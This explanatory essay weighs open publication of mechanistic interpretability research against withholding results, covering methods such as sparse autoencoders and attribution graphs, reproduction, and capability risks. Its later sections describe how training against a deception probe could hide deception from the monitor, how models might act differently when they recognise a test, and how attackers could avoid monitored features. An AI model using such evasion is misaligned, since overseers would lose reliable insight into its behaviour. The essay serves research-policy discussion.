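# The Case for Publishing Interpretability Research Openly: Field Growth, Replication and Scrutiny

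## What interpretability researchers can publish, and what each kind of release lets others do

Interpretability research studies how the internal workings of a trained AI model produce its outputs. Developers of modern AI systems design a training process that adjusts a model's weights (often billions of numbers) until it does its task well, rather than writing its abilities by hand. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. Interpretability researchers try to supply that understanding afterwards, so that people can predict what a model will do, notice dangerous behaviour and correct it.

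Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of the interpretability research, alongside universities and small independent groups. People in and around the field disagree about how much of it to release. Supporters of openness say that publishing built the field, that it lets outsiders test and correct claims, and that without it the public has no reason to accept a company's internal safety evidence. Others worry that a better understanding of AI models will also help people build more powerful ones. Both arguments depend on what is released, because outsiders can do much more with downloadable weights than with a blog post.

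### Finding a feature and turning it up

In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported finding a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the model processed a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it also responded to pictures of the bridge and to discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Researchers call this a feature, meaning a pattern of internal activity that appears to stand for one concept.

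A pattern that appears when a model processes a topic might not affect what the model does with it, so the researchers intervened. When they turned up the strength of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge, as Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes. Changing a model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes is called steering.

Sharkey and colleagues describe the general method in three steps: break the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Most people call such work mechanistic interpretability, though Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses of the term. The strictest requires a causal claim, and the loosest covers the whole field.

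### The main tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's internal activity. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with a model of three neurons. A researcher records the neurons' activity while the model processes many texts about cats, averages it, and gets the values 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and the probe measures how closely the activity on a new text lines up with it. Researchers have to choose the concept in advance, and the probe finds only a correlation, since the model may never use the information the probe detects. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods, without proper experimental design, seemed to extract more information from random embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) than from trained representations.

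A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It addresses a difficulty that had held up earlier work: a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent many more concepts than they have neurons. An SAE is an extra network that researchers train on recordings of a model's activity. It turns a list of activity values *h* into a much longer list *z*, often 32 times as long or more, and then rebuilds *h* from *z*. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write the two steps as

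$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad h' = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$$

where *f* keeps every entry of *z* at zero or above, and the *W* and *b* terms are what the SAE learns. Training pushes the copy *h'* close to the original while keeping most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry is a feature, and people work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, the bridge among them, in this way. The copy is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran GPT-4 on the output of an SAE with 16 million features instead of its real activity, and its performance fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

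An SAE shows what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and predicts the MLP's output using sparse, readable features. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with a CLT. On a test set that excluded easy predictions, the modified model and the original agreed on the most likely next word or word fragment half of the time.

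With a CLT in hand, researchers can draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. The influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active *s* is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The method holds the model's attention fixed, and the influences then add up exactly: the total input to a feature is the sum of the arrows leading into it. Wherever the CLT fails to match the real model, the graph contains an error node, which nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and gave up about a fifth of the behaviour that the full graph explained.

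In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Haiku completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which, together with features for capitals, led to features that promote the word "Austin". It also contained a shortcut. The team then repeated the analysis with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original sentence and activated the California ones, Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento".

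That swap closely resembles activation patching, in which researchers record a model's internal activity on one input and insert it while the model processes another. If the output changes to match the first run's, the inserted activity carried the information that made the two outputs differ.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The graphs also hold attention fixed, which leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can supply "Sally" using an induction head, a part that finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continues it the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graph for this sentence traced the answer back to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model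 attended to that word.

### Reproduction, replication and tests of generality

Reproduction means running the same method on the same model and data to see whether the result is the same. It catches mistakes in code, arithmetic and reporting.

Replication means testing the same claim again, often on another model or with other tools. In 2023, researchers worked out how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, picks a number larger than a given one. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits the question using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

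A test of generality examines how far a claim or method extends beyond its original setting. For example, *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that processes both images and text, after training new transcoders for it.

A failed reproduction counts directly against the original report, but a failed replication on a different model may mean either that the claim is wrong or that the two models differ. Because models can differ, finding a mechanism in one only makes it more plausible that another has it too. Researchers use "reproduction" and "replication" loosely. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint 2025 post by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode Research, write that "replications" of circuit tracing on small open models "reproduced many of the findings" on Haiku, although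 nobody in that effort re-ran the Haiku experiments on Haiku.

### What a research group can release

The smallest release is a claim in a blog post or informal note. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, publishes monthly collections of small updates alongside full papers on its website, Transformer Circuits Thread. Readers of such a note can follow the idea, argue with it and look for the same effect in another model. They can't reproduce the result if the note omits the exact settings, and they can't know how many attempts failed before the one reported.

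A full paper makes replication practical. Ameisen and colleagues gave the equations, the pruning procedure, guidance on building a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a long account of what goes wrong, and shared the code for their graph viewer. A competent team can rebuild the method from this, but doing so takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Hanna and colleagues found that no public implementation existed when they began writing their own, and that few researchers had assembled features into circuits because the necessary software was complicated and spread across several libraries.

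Released code removes much of that work. Anthropic published circuit-tracer, the library that Hanna and colleagues wrote, on 29 May 2025, two months after the papers. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can generate their own attribution graphs on supported models, view and annotate them, and change feature values to test a hypothesis. The library can handle models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. It does not train transcoders, so a user has to supply a model with public weights and a set of transcoders already trained for it.

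This is why trained tools count as a separate kind of release. The Gemma graphs in circuit-tracer use transcoders from Gemma Scope, a collection from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and the joint post adds several pre-trained CLTs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, also lists Alibaba's Qwen Scope and individual researchers' SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss and Olmo 3. A shared dictionary of features saves others from training their own and lets two people argue about the same feature. Its users also inherit the choices of whoever trained it. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

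Model weights matter most, because nobody can compute a model's internal activity without them. An outsider with only the weights can train probes and SAEs, patch activations and steer the model. They cannot repeat the training that produced it, so questions about where a feature came from may stay unanswered.

A hosted demonstration requires the least of its users. Neuronpedia's version of circuit-tracer runs in a web browser, and visitors had made more than 7,000 graphs with it by the time of the joint post. *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (Lin, 2025) reports that steering was added in August 2025. Someone without special hardware or programming skill can test a hunch there within minutes, though only on the models and dictionaries the host offers.

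Many releases mix these elements, and a group can say openly which parts of its work others can reproduce. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a paper on locating where a model stores a fact, includes a "reproducibility boundary". Anyone can regenerate the paper's main tables from a 23-megabyte dataset with ordinary data-handling software. To try the method on a new fact, a user needs a graphics processor, permission to download Gemma-2-2B, a particular version of circuit-tracer and some model-editing code that the release omits. An outsider who wants to check how the paper got its data from the model therefore has to rebuild part of the system.

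Open code and tools also let outsiders extend a method. Ameisen and colleagues grouped related features by hand, which was slow, and none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to do the grouping, with 15 graphs from Hanna and colleagues as the reference. The test covers only one model and one set of transcoders, but it needed nothing private.

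### What Anthropic released about Haiku, and what it kept

A company can publish a great deal about its interpretability research and still not release the models it studied. For its work on Haiku, Anthropic released two long papers, the equations, the viewer, interactive graphs for the case studies and, later, working code. It withheld Haiku's weights and the 30-million-feature CLT its researchers trained on Haiku. It also did not share its own 18-layer model, on which Ameisen and colleagues ran much of their systematic evaluation.

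For the Texas step, a reader can open the published graph, click through the features and judge whether the "Texas" labels fit. Anyone with access to Haiku could confirm that it completes the sentence with "Austin". An outsider can run circuit-tracer on Gemma-2-2B, where the joint post describes a similar path through Texas. But nobody outside Anthropic can suppress the Texas features in Haiku and watch the answer change, or draw the graph for a sentence that Anthropic did not choose.

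The second restriction is probably more serious. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect, and offer them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts. Learning how common those mechanisms are in Haiku would require running many more prompts, including the roughly three quarters on which the method yields little. Only Anthropic can do this, because only it has the model and the CLT.

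## The argument for publishing by default

In April 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked what people in their field should publish. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* responded to colleagues who worried about capability externalities, the unintended contributions that safety research makes to more powerful AI. It gave five reasons to publish before addressing that worry.

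The argument starts from the premise that alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, is probably a hard problem. Even coming close to a solution likely takes many people who coordinate and patch together different approaches, and that is much harder if the work stays private. Publishing also lets more people build on the work, especially newcomers and researchers with few connections, who may never see a document that circulates in a small group.

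Publishing also brings legitimacy. It gets unknown researchers noticed, academic careers depend on it, and organisations can show grantmakers their published work. Hobbhahn and Chan list movement building as a separate reason, since people outside the alignment field come across interpretability at machine learning conferences and some of them get interested. Their last reason is accountability and feedback. Researchers who expect strangers to read their work take more care to explain it and to make sure the findings hold up, and those readers can respond with criticism.

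The post later weakens its own list by saying that most of a project's direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics. It calls the remaining benefits vaguer, like community building, or more personal, like citations. If that is right, sharing results within the small community would capture much of the value. The post also considers publication good only so long as it does not advance capabilities (what AI systems can do) more than alignment, and it recommends showing the riskier results to a few trusted people first. In its view, a paper that reports one more circuit, meaning a set of model parts that together carry out some behaviour, carries very little risk.

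Readers of the post added arguments that don't depend on the size of the alignment community. One pointed out that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so anything that speeds up interpretability should help it catch up. Another thought people underestimate the value of publishing because they expect a single clean insight to solve interpretability. If progress comes from many small improvements to shared tools, secrecy does much more harm, since people can't improve tools they never get. A third reader, who has students at the University of Melbourne, observed that academics will publish something anyway, and asked whether it would be better for them to publish interpretability or capabilities research.

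### Three opinions from 2023

Hobbhahn and Chan also printed the opinions of five people they had consulted. Two wanted more secrecy, and the other three leaned towards publishing, for quite different reasons.

A contributor identified only as Richard thought it was straightforwardly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability work. He ranked the objections so low among things to worry about that he assumed people who raised them were mostly following a moral rule and had not estimated the harm. He doubted that anyone should apply new moral rules to such complicated decisions. He also thought other questions of principle were more important, such as how the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, should deal with AI companies. Richard gave no estimate of the harm either, so his ranking of these worries is a matter of opinion.

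Many techniques that make a model easier to interpret also make it worse at its task, and Stephen Casper thought it might be especially important to publish those. His examples include adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to fool it, and methods that push a network to divide its work among separate modules. A competitor who adopts such a technique gets a model that is easier to understand but performs worse, so capabilities researchers have little to exploit. Casper allowed for exceptions, such as tools for editing models. The argument that lower performance makes a technique safe to share also doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, because they describe a finished model without changing it.

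Casper doubted that the worry should focus on mechanistic interpretability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, was already changing the world, and people were only then asking whether that had been good. He thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Anthropic before joining DeepMind, agreed with that last point. He wrote that most research that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. If researchers avoid such projects from the start, they can publish nearly everything that results, though Nanda admitted that the harm can be hard to foresee.

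Nanda mainly wanted to develop the field. He considered getting good at interpretability crucial, thought researchers were still bad at it, and wanted a large field that included academics with no particular interest in safety. He accepted that some of them would be excited about capabilities, calling "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard and describing himself as "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He still wanted researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone build stronger models without adding to anyone's understanding. He thought tracing indirect effects, such as someone else later building on a basic insight, was too hard to be worth it. He told newcomers in particular to stop worrying, because an unmentored first project is very unlikely to produce a capabilities advance by accident.

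Nanda still took the danger seriously. Two months earlier he had told Daniel Filan, on the AI safety podcast AXRP, that speeding up capabilities was by far his strongest guess for how his work might do more harm than good. He was very concerned about publishing anything closely tied to improving the most advanced models, such as finding and fixing their flaws. He was more relaxed about studies of smaller models, explanations of particular circuits, better techniques and general insights into deep learning. So even the contributor most opposed to secrecy would hesitate to release some work, and the default he defended covers the rest.

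### Publishing before the evidence is conclusive

A researcher can agree with all of this and still wait to publish until a result is solid. A year before the Hobbhahn and Chan post, a group at Anthropic that included Nanda had argued against waiting. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied why language models predict text better when they have more preceding text. They called this ability in-context learning and suspected that most of it came from induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text.

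"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models over the course of training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. The models gained most of their in-context learning during a short period early in training, and induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers altered the architecture so that this period came at a different point, both changes moved together. The paper rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large models.

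They published anyway and gave two reasons. Other researchers could build on the results and settle the claim. Indirect evidence of this kind would also probably become common as the field advanced, so they wanted "to establish a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive".

The norm adds a good deal to the 2023 list because it extends the case for openness from finished results to partial ones. But readers may remember a claim and forget that it was provisional. Olsson and colleagues reduced that risk by grading each argument separately for small and large models, which gave critics a list of the weak points. The same paper also worried Hobbhahn and Chan, who reported that two recent capabilities papers had cited it as a core motivation.

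### Later defences, and whether anyone has changed their mind

Defenders writing in 2025 and 2026 have focused more on checking results than on attracting people, perhaps because the field has already attracted many. Nanda said in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right and that the two teams' methods had made their results impossible to compare directly. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a result, in medical software for instance, would have had no good way to choose between the two explanations.

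Small technical choices can change an interpretability result. Lan and colleagues note that in activation patching, the parts of the model that appear most important can depend on whether researchers measure the change in output with the model's raw scores for possible next words or with the probabilities computed from them. A reader who sees only the headline finding can't tell which measure the researchers used or what the other would have shown.

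Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for material that doesn't fit in papers, including reproductions, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results. Much of this already exists, but it is scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where it is hard to find and easily lost. Researchers would get credit for contributing, since checking other people's work currently does little for a career. They would also use the platform to agree on minimal guidelines for good experiments. Software would trace each claim to its evidence and assumptions, and warn readers when an assumption turned out to be false. Lan and colleagues want all this done in the open because the alternative is standards set by "potentially corruptible authorities based on opaque reasons". They think this approach suits interpretability because the research costs less than in many other fields and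 has developed largely in open online communities.

The proposal acknowledges several of its gaps. The platform has no users yet, and checking the largest models exhaustively may take more computing power than anyone can afford. The proposal also grants that studies from leading experts already go through rigorous internal checks, which somewhat weakens the case for outside review of the groups that study the most important models. Another gap is that a public platform could collect criticism of the Haiku papers without enabling anyone to rerun the Haiku experiments.

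Automation makes checking research more urgent. According to Chenhao Tan's *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), AI agents already carry out interpretability research when instructed, and the difficulty has shifted from getting them to run experiments to reviewing and trusting what they produce. His system, MechEvalAgent, tests whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same result when rerun, and whether the finding generalises. Tan writes about automated research, not publication policy, but an outsider who wants to rerun an agent's experiments needs the code, the data and the model.

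In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), argues that because nobody can see inside AI models, it is hard to find definitive evidence of the risks and hard to rally support for dealing with them. Interpretability could supply that evidence, but it would presumably win little support if people had to take a company's word for what its researchers had found.

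Of the 2023 contributors, Nanda has changed his mind about a related question. He told Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is "probably dead". He was judging how completely researchers will ever understand a model, and he did not extend that judgement to publishing. He has continued to release material for others to use, including a 2025 guide to good experimental practice that Lan and colleagues cite. None of the other contributors appears to have publicly retracted a 2023 opinion, but this is weak evidence of what they think now, when AI systems are far more capable.

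### Four premises

Nobody above sets out the whole case as a single argument, but their reasons fit together into one with four premises:

1. Understanding AI models well enough to make them safe takes many researchers.
2. Authors miss errors in their own work.
3. People outside the group that produced a result need to be able to rely on it.
4. Releasing the work does little harm.

The field's need for many researchers is a reason to release whatever saves other people the most effort, such as code, trained tools and clear explanations. It doesn't quite require public release, because a large private network that shared freely among its members would also put many people to work. Newcomers would struggle to join a field they couldn't see, but how much open release has helped attract them is an empirical question.

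Authors may miss their own errors, so they should release enough detail for a critic to find them, including exact settings, data and failed attempts. A few sceptical reviewers bound by confidentiality could catch many of these errors, but publication also opens the work to critics the authors did not choose.

When people rely on a result to make a decision, someone independent has to be able to test the claim, not just read about the experiment. This matters a great deal when a company cites internal evidence that its model is safe, but hardly at all for an exploratory note about GPT-2. An outside inspector with full access might be enough, but then the public has to trust the inspector.

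That release does little harm is no reason to publish anything. A harmless result that nobody needs can stay unpublished without loss. What the premise supports is the word "default": researchers can release their work without first weighing the dangers of each paper. As a rough formula, publishing is worthwhile when

$$B_{\text{labour}} + B_{\text{correction}} + B_{\text{reliance}} > H$$

where the *B* terms are the benefits of extra researchers, of corrected errors and of results that others can rely on, and *H* is the expected harm.

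If *H* is close to zero, any one of the benefits is enough to justify publishing. Even if a small team could do all the necessary research, its members would still make mistakes, and outsiders would still need grounds to believe them. Even if the team never made mistakes, outsiders couldn't know that, and other researchers could still use its tools. Removing one benefit changes which releases matter most, but the others are still a reason to publish.

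If *H* is large, publishing may be a mistake even if all three benefits are real. Some results would still be worth releasing, but someone would have to judge each one, so publishing would no longer be the default. Hobbhahn and Chan thought it likely that better interpretability tools would help alignment and capabilities in similar proportion. In that case *H* grows as the field succeeds, and a good record from when the tools were weak is little evidence that publishing will remain safe.

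Some defences of interpretability research make it harder to hold that publishing it does little harm. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford essay, answers doubts about the field's usefulness partly by crediting the close study of attention mechanisms with "numerous fundamental improvements" to models. Anyone who uses that argument and also favours publishing by default has to explain why those improvements do little harm, perhaps because they were small or capabilities researchers would have found them anyway.

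## The argument for holding some results back

Publishing by default makes sense only if publishing does little harm. Hobbhahn and Chan, who made the 2023 case for openness, doubted that the harm would stay small. They argued that people can improve a system more easily once they understand it, so interpretability research could make AI more powerful. Better biology led to better medicine, and they expected a better understanding of neural networks to have a similar effect.

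### Three routes to more capable AI

Interpretability research would advance AI capabilities most directly if a project itself produced a better model. Researchers might redesign a network to make it readable and find that it also performs better. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened. The closest was Anthropic's SoLU paper, which changed the function that a model's neurons apply. This made the neurons easier to interpret with almost no loss in performance. Casper's point that readable models usually perform worse is therefore only a tendency, but SoLU is still not an example of interpretability work making a model stronger.

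In the second route, an interpretability paper explains how models do something, and a reader uses the explanation to design an architecture that does it better or more efficiently. The two capabilities papers that drew on the induction heads work took this route, and Hobbhahn and Chan checked the connection with the papers' authors. The original researchers can't easily predict such uses and may never hear of them.

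The third route is faster iteration. Developers who want a model to have some property often train it, test it, guess what went wrong and try again. A tool that reliably detected whether the model had learned a concept would shorten each round. The company Goodfire has since adopted a similar aim. Its *Intentional Design* (2026) describes current training as an expensive process of guess-and-check and proposes using interpretability to guide it.

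This third route complicates the case for openness, because the code and trained tools that help a growing field most are also what a developer would need to iterate faster.

### Why a harmless record may not last

Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities by 2023. Most advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error, without any detailed understanding of what networks do. But they thought a tool's usefulness for capabilities probably rises in proportion to its usefulness for safety. If so, the field may have been harmless only because its tools were too weak to be useful for either.

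Lucius Bushnaq made a stronger version of this argument in the post. He thought interpretability had failed to improve AI largely because it was "really bad". He guessed that to align a model and detect deception, researchers would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. He expected that much insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. He saw little reason to think current architectures were close to the best that the hardware and data allow, because people had found them mostly by poorly informed guesswork.

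A comment under the post compares the problem to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. Some insights might help safety slightly more than capabilities, but the commenter doubted that anyone could pick them out in advance and thought people would often know which they were only years after publication.

However, harm that grows in proportion to a result's usefulness doesn't by itself justify secrecy. Suppose a result of usefulness $u$ brings a safety benefit of $a \cdot u$ and a capability harm of $c \cdot u$. Publishing is then worthwhile whenever $a > c$, however large $u$ becomes. In 2023, Nanda accepted that real understanding would help both alignment and capabilities in a fairly correlated way, but still thought interpretability was far better on net than most capabilities work.

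People who want secrecy therefore need a further claim, usually about which kind of insight will come first. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a post from December 2023, the author strongly expects that people who understand networks will learn how to make AI much more capable before they learn how to align it. Someone who can see inside a network, the post argues, will easily spot wasteful or duplicated work, which helps in designing a better architecture. If that is right, published results will for a time strengthen AI without yet making it safe. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured which kind of insight comes first.

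Rising costs might also make the past a poor guide. A reader of a related post by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had doubted that interpretability would lead to capability gains, because researchers seemed to make progress by tinkering with architectures. The reader also reported a counterargument from a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others, that tinkering costs more as models become larger, so researchers may start looking to interpretability for ideas they used to find by trial and error.

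Hobbhahn and Chan thought that most findings have little impact and a few have a great deal, as the paper that introduced the transformer did. Their example was a breakthrough on superposition, the overlap of concepts that makes single neurons hard to interpret. It could greatly improve people's ability to understand models, and it could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computation a transformer does.

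A good record of minor publications is weak evidence about a major one. If one result in a hundred were dangerous, someone who released five at random would see no harm about 95 percent of the time, since $0.99^5 \approx 0.95$. As Hobbhahn and Chan pointed out, the benefits are just as unevenly distributed, so the unevenness alone doesn't settle whether to publish the rare important result. It does suggest that researchers should be most careful about a few decisions. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a sparse coding scheme for superposition less risky than a fundamental insight into transformers that made every overlapping feature readable. Sparse autoencoders are a sparse coding scheme, so they are of the less risky kind.

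Publication also can't be undone. Someone may have saved a copy, an archive may hold the page, and a reader who remembers the method can rebuild it. A researcher who waits can still publish next year. This asymmetry is why Hobbhahn and Chan recommended caution by default, even though they thought publishing was good in most cases. Waiting has a downside too, since other people lose a year in which they could have corrected the work or built on it.

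### Leaked tests, attackers and AI readers

Hobbhahn and Chan thought some other harms were much less important than capability gains. One is that fascinating results could add to the hype around AI, and two others involve tests that stop working.

Suppose researchers build a good detector for deception and publish it. A developer could then train a model until the detector finds nothing. With a probe, the developer can add the probe's score to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

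$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, p(h)$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures how badly the model does its job, $p(h)$ is the probe's deception score for the internal activity $h$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that score. Training can lower $p(h)$ by making the model less deceptive or by moving the signs of deception to a part of the model's activity that the probe doesn't measure, and the developer can't tell from the score which happened. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted to keep some safety tests in reserve.

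This worry became much more prominent in early 2026, when critics objected to Goodfire's plans. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a discussion Satya Benson started that February, one participant argues that selection pressure will shift to whatever parts of the model people don't understand. For this reason, many in the AI safety community call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

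In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda disagreed with the taboo. He thought that after training a model against a fixed probe, researchers could probably train a new one. He was more worried about developers retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model might then become hard to probe at all. He also questioned how much there was to protect, since he didn't yet trust any lie detector and considered Anthropic's use of interpretability in its system cards (developers' reports on a model's tests and risks) experimental. He wanted the research done because nobody knew the answers.

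Some replies to Nanda were about what companies would do with such research. One objector expected companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that adding these methods to a leading company's training systems would be so much trouble that the company would do it only for large gains. Another participant thought the changes would take only a few days.

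Secrecy protects a test only if it keeps the test from the people who train the model. The companies that train the most capable models also employ many interpretability researchers, so a detector invented at one of them is already within reach of its training team. An outside auditor would be better placed to keep private tests from that team. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a different remedy, which relies on releasing more. A company that trains a model on interpretability techniques would have to publish the version from before that training, make it equally available, and run evaluations on it.

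The other lesser worry is that future AI systems will read the research. Hobbhahn and Chan expected models to browse the internet and to understand descriptions of how they work and how people measure their safety. AI systems now commonly browse the web. Developers could filter what models read, but no filter would catch everything. To benefit from a paper on probes, though, a model would have to understand it and also have some control over its own internal activity, or a way to behave differently when it recognised a test. Withholding the details of a particular test seems more useful against this than withholding general methods, which many textbooks and lectures will repeat.

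Human attackers are a more immediate concern. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, a published analysis might reveal how a model refuses dangerous requests. Attackers who know which of a model's features a developer monitors can look for inputs that don't activate them. The review recommends withholding some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour. It also advises researchers who find a flaw in a deployed model to work with the developer on a fix before publishing. It still opposes general restrictions on interpretability research, because a better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders.

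### A community closed to the outside

Nate Soares proposed the most ambitious alternative to open publishing. He told Hobbhahn and Chan that if he had magic coordination powers, he would create a large and thriving interpretability community whose members shared research freely among themselves and kept it from the rest of the world. They would also commit not to use the research to advance capabilities until humanity understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely.

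In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares still supported interpretability research and thought that openly published capabilities research was a much more urgent problem. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and he thought that closing the field would hinder the growth it needed. But he expected successful researchers to come across serious capability improvements before their work was good enough to save anyone, and he thought they would have to keep their work private from that point.

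Soares and the defenders of openness therefore agreed about much of the work of 2023 but disagreed about how researchers should act as they approached success. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post asked whether people would publish a tool that could explain an entire network, circuit by circuit, in plain terms. A defender of publishing was unsure, because the main benefit of publishing is that it speeds up interpretability, and such a tool would have more or less solved the problem already.

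Bushnaq wanted people to prepare early, because in 2023 organisations had little infrastructure for discussing sensitive results with one another with some security and trust. He suggested non-disclosure agreements and vetting, or at least stronger norms of secrecy and agreements based on honour alone. He feared that researchers who waited until they needed these arrangements would lose time when it was most precious. A reply to Soares similarly suggested central lists of trusted people and organisations and perhaps a forum off the public internet, though its writer admitted that such measures would make research less efficient. Bushnaq has continued to publish, and Goodfire lists a May 2026 paper by him and colleagues. This is compatible with his 2023 view, which concerned fundamental insights that the field might not have reached.

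James Payor, another commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, expected that Anthropic's Transformer Circuits work was "pretty harmful to publish", though he called it great and was glad to have read it. Such work attracts people who want to improve architectures as well as people who want to understand them, and Payor thought improving models was easier and had more attention, workers and incentives behind it. He also distrusted prestige as a goal, because capabilities researchers would give the most credit to whatever helped them. He preferred to recruit people through workshops with selected guests. He conceded in the same discussion that not much had happened yet in either direction, so his judgement was a prediction about the work's effects.

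Payor's critics argued that he had left out a large benefit of publishing. Excellent public work attracts researchers who then produce more of it, and they may include people nobody would have thought to invite. A closed community would shut out newcomers and have to recruit without showing people its work.

Secrecy also slows the improvement of shared tools. In a comment on Soares's post, 1a3orn expected good public tools to speed up capabilities and was willing to accept that. To 1a3orn, a world where AI was six months further ahead after five years, but everyone could easily look inside their models, seemed better than a slower world without those tools. How good this trade-off is depends on whether six months is roughly right, and 1a3orn offered that figure only as an illustration.

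Nobody in these discussions could point to a closed community that had worked. Asked for case studies, Payor said that, lacking better ideas, he mostly meant keeping work within a single research group, and that he had no good answer for independent researchers or small organisations. He imagined a preprint server where authors choose their readers and readers sign a promise not to use the work to advance AI capabilities. He couldn't picture it working, but thought it might contain part of an answer.

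The AI company Conjecture went further than most towards a practical system. Under its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, every secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it, and an appointed coordinator has access to all such projects. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.) When two organisations collaborate on a secret project, both coordinators have access to it. The policy relies mostly on reputation, since anyone who leaks an agreed secret will lose the trust of a small field. Reputation gets harder to rely on as the field grows to hundreds of people, many of whom have never met, but Soares wanted a large community.

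Companies are a further difficulty because their research teams strongly influence the field, as Sharkey and colleagues observe. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had not committed to avoiding capabilities advances. A closed community that excluded such companies would lose much of the field's expertise and its access to the most capable models. If it included them, the results would go to organisations that could use them to build stronger AI, while outsiders would be unable to see them.

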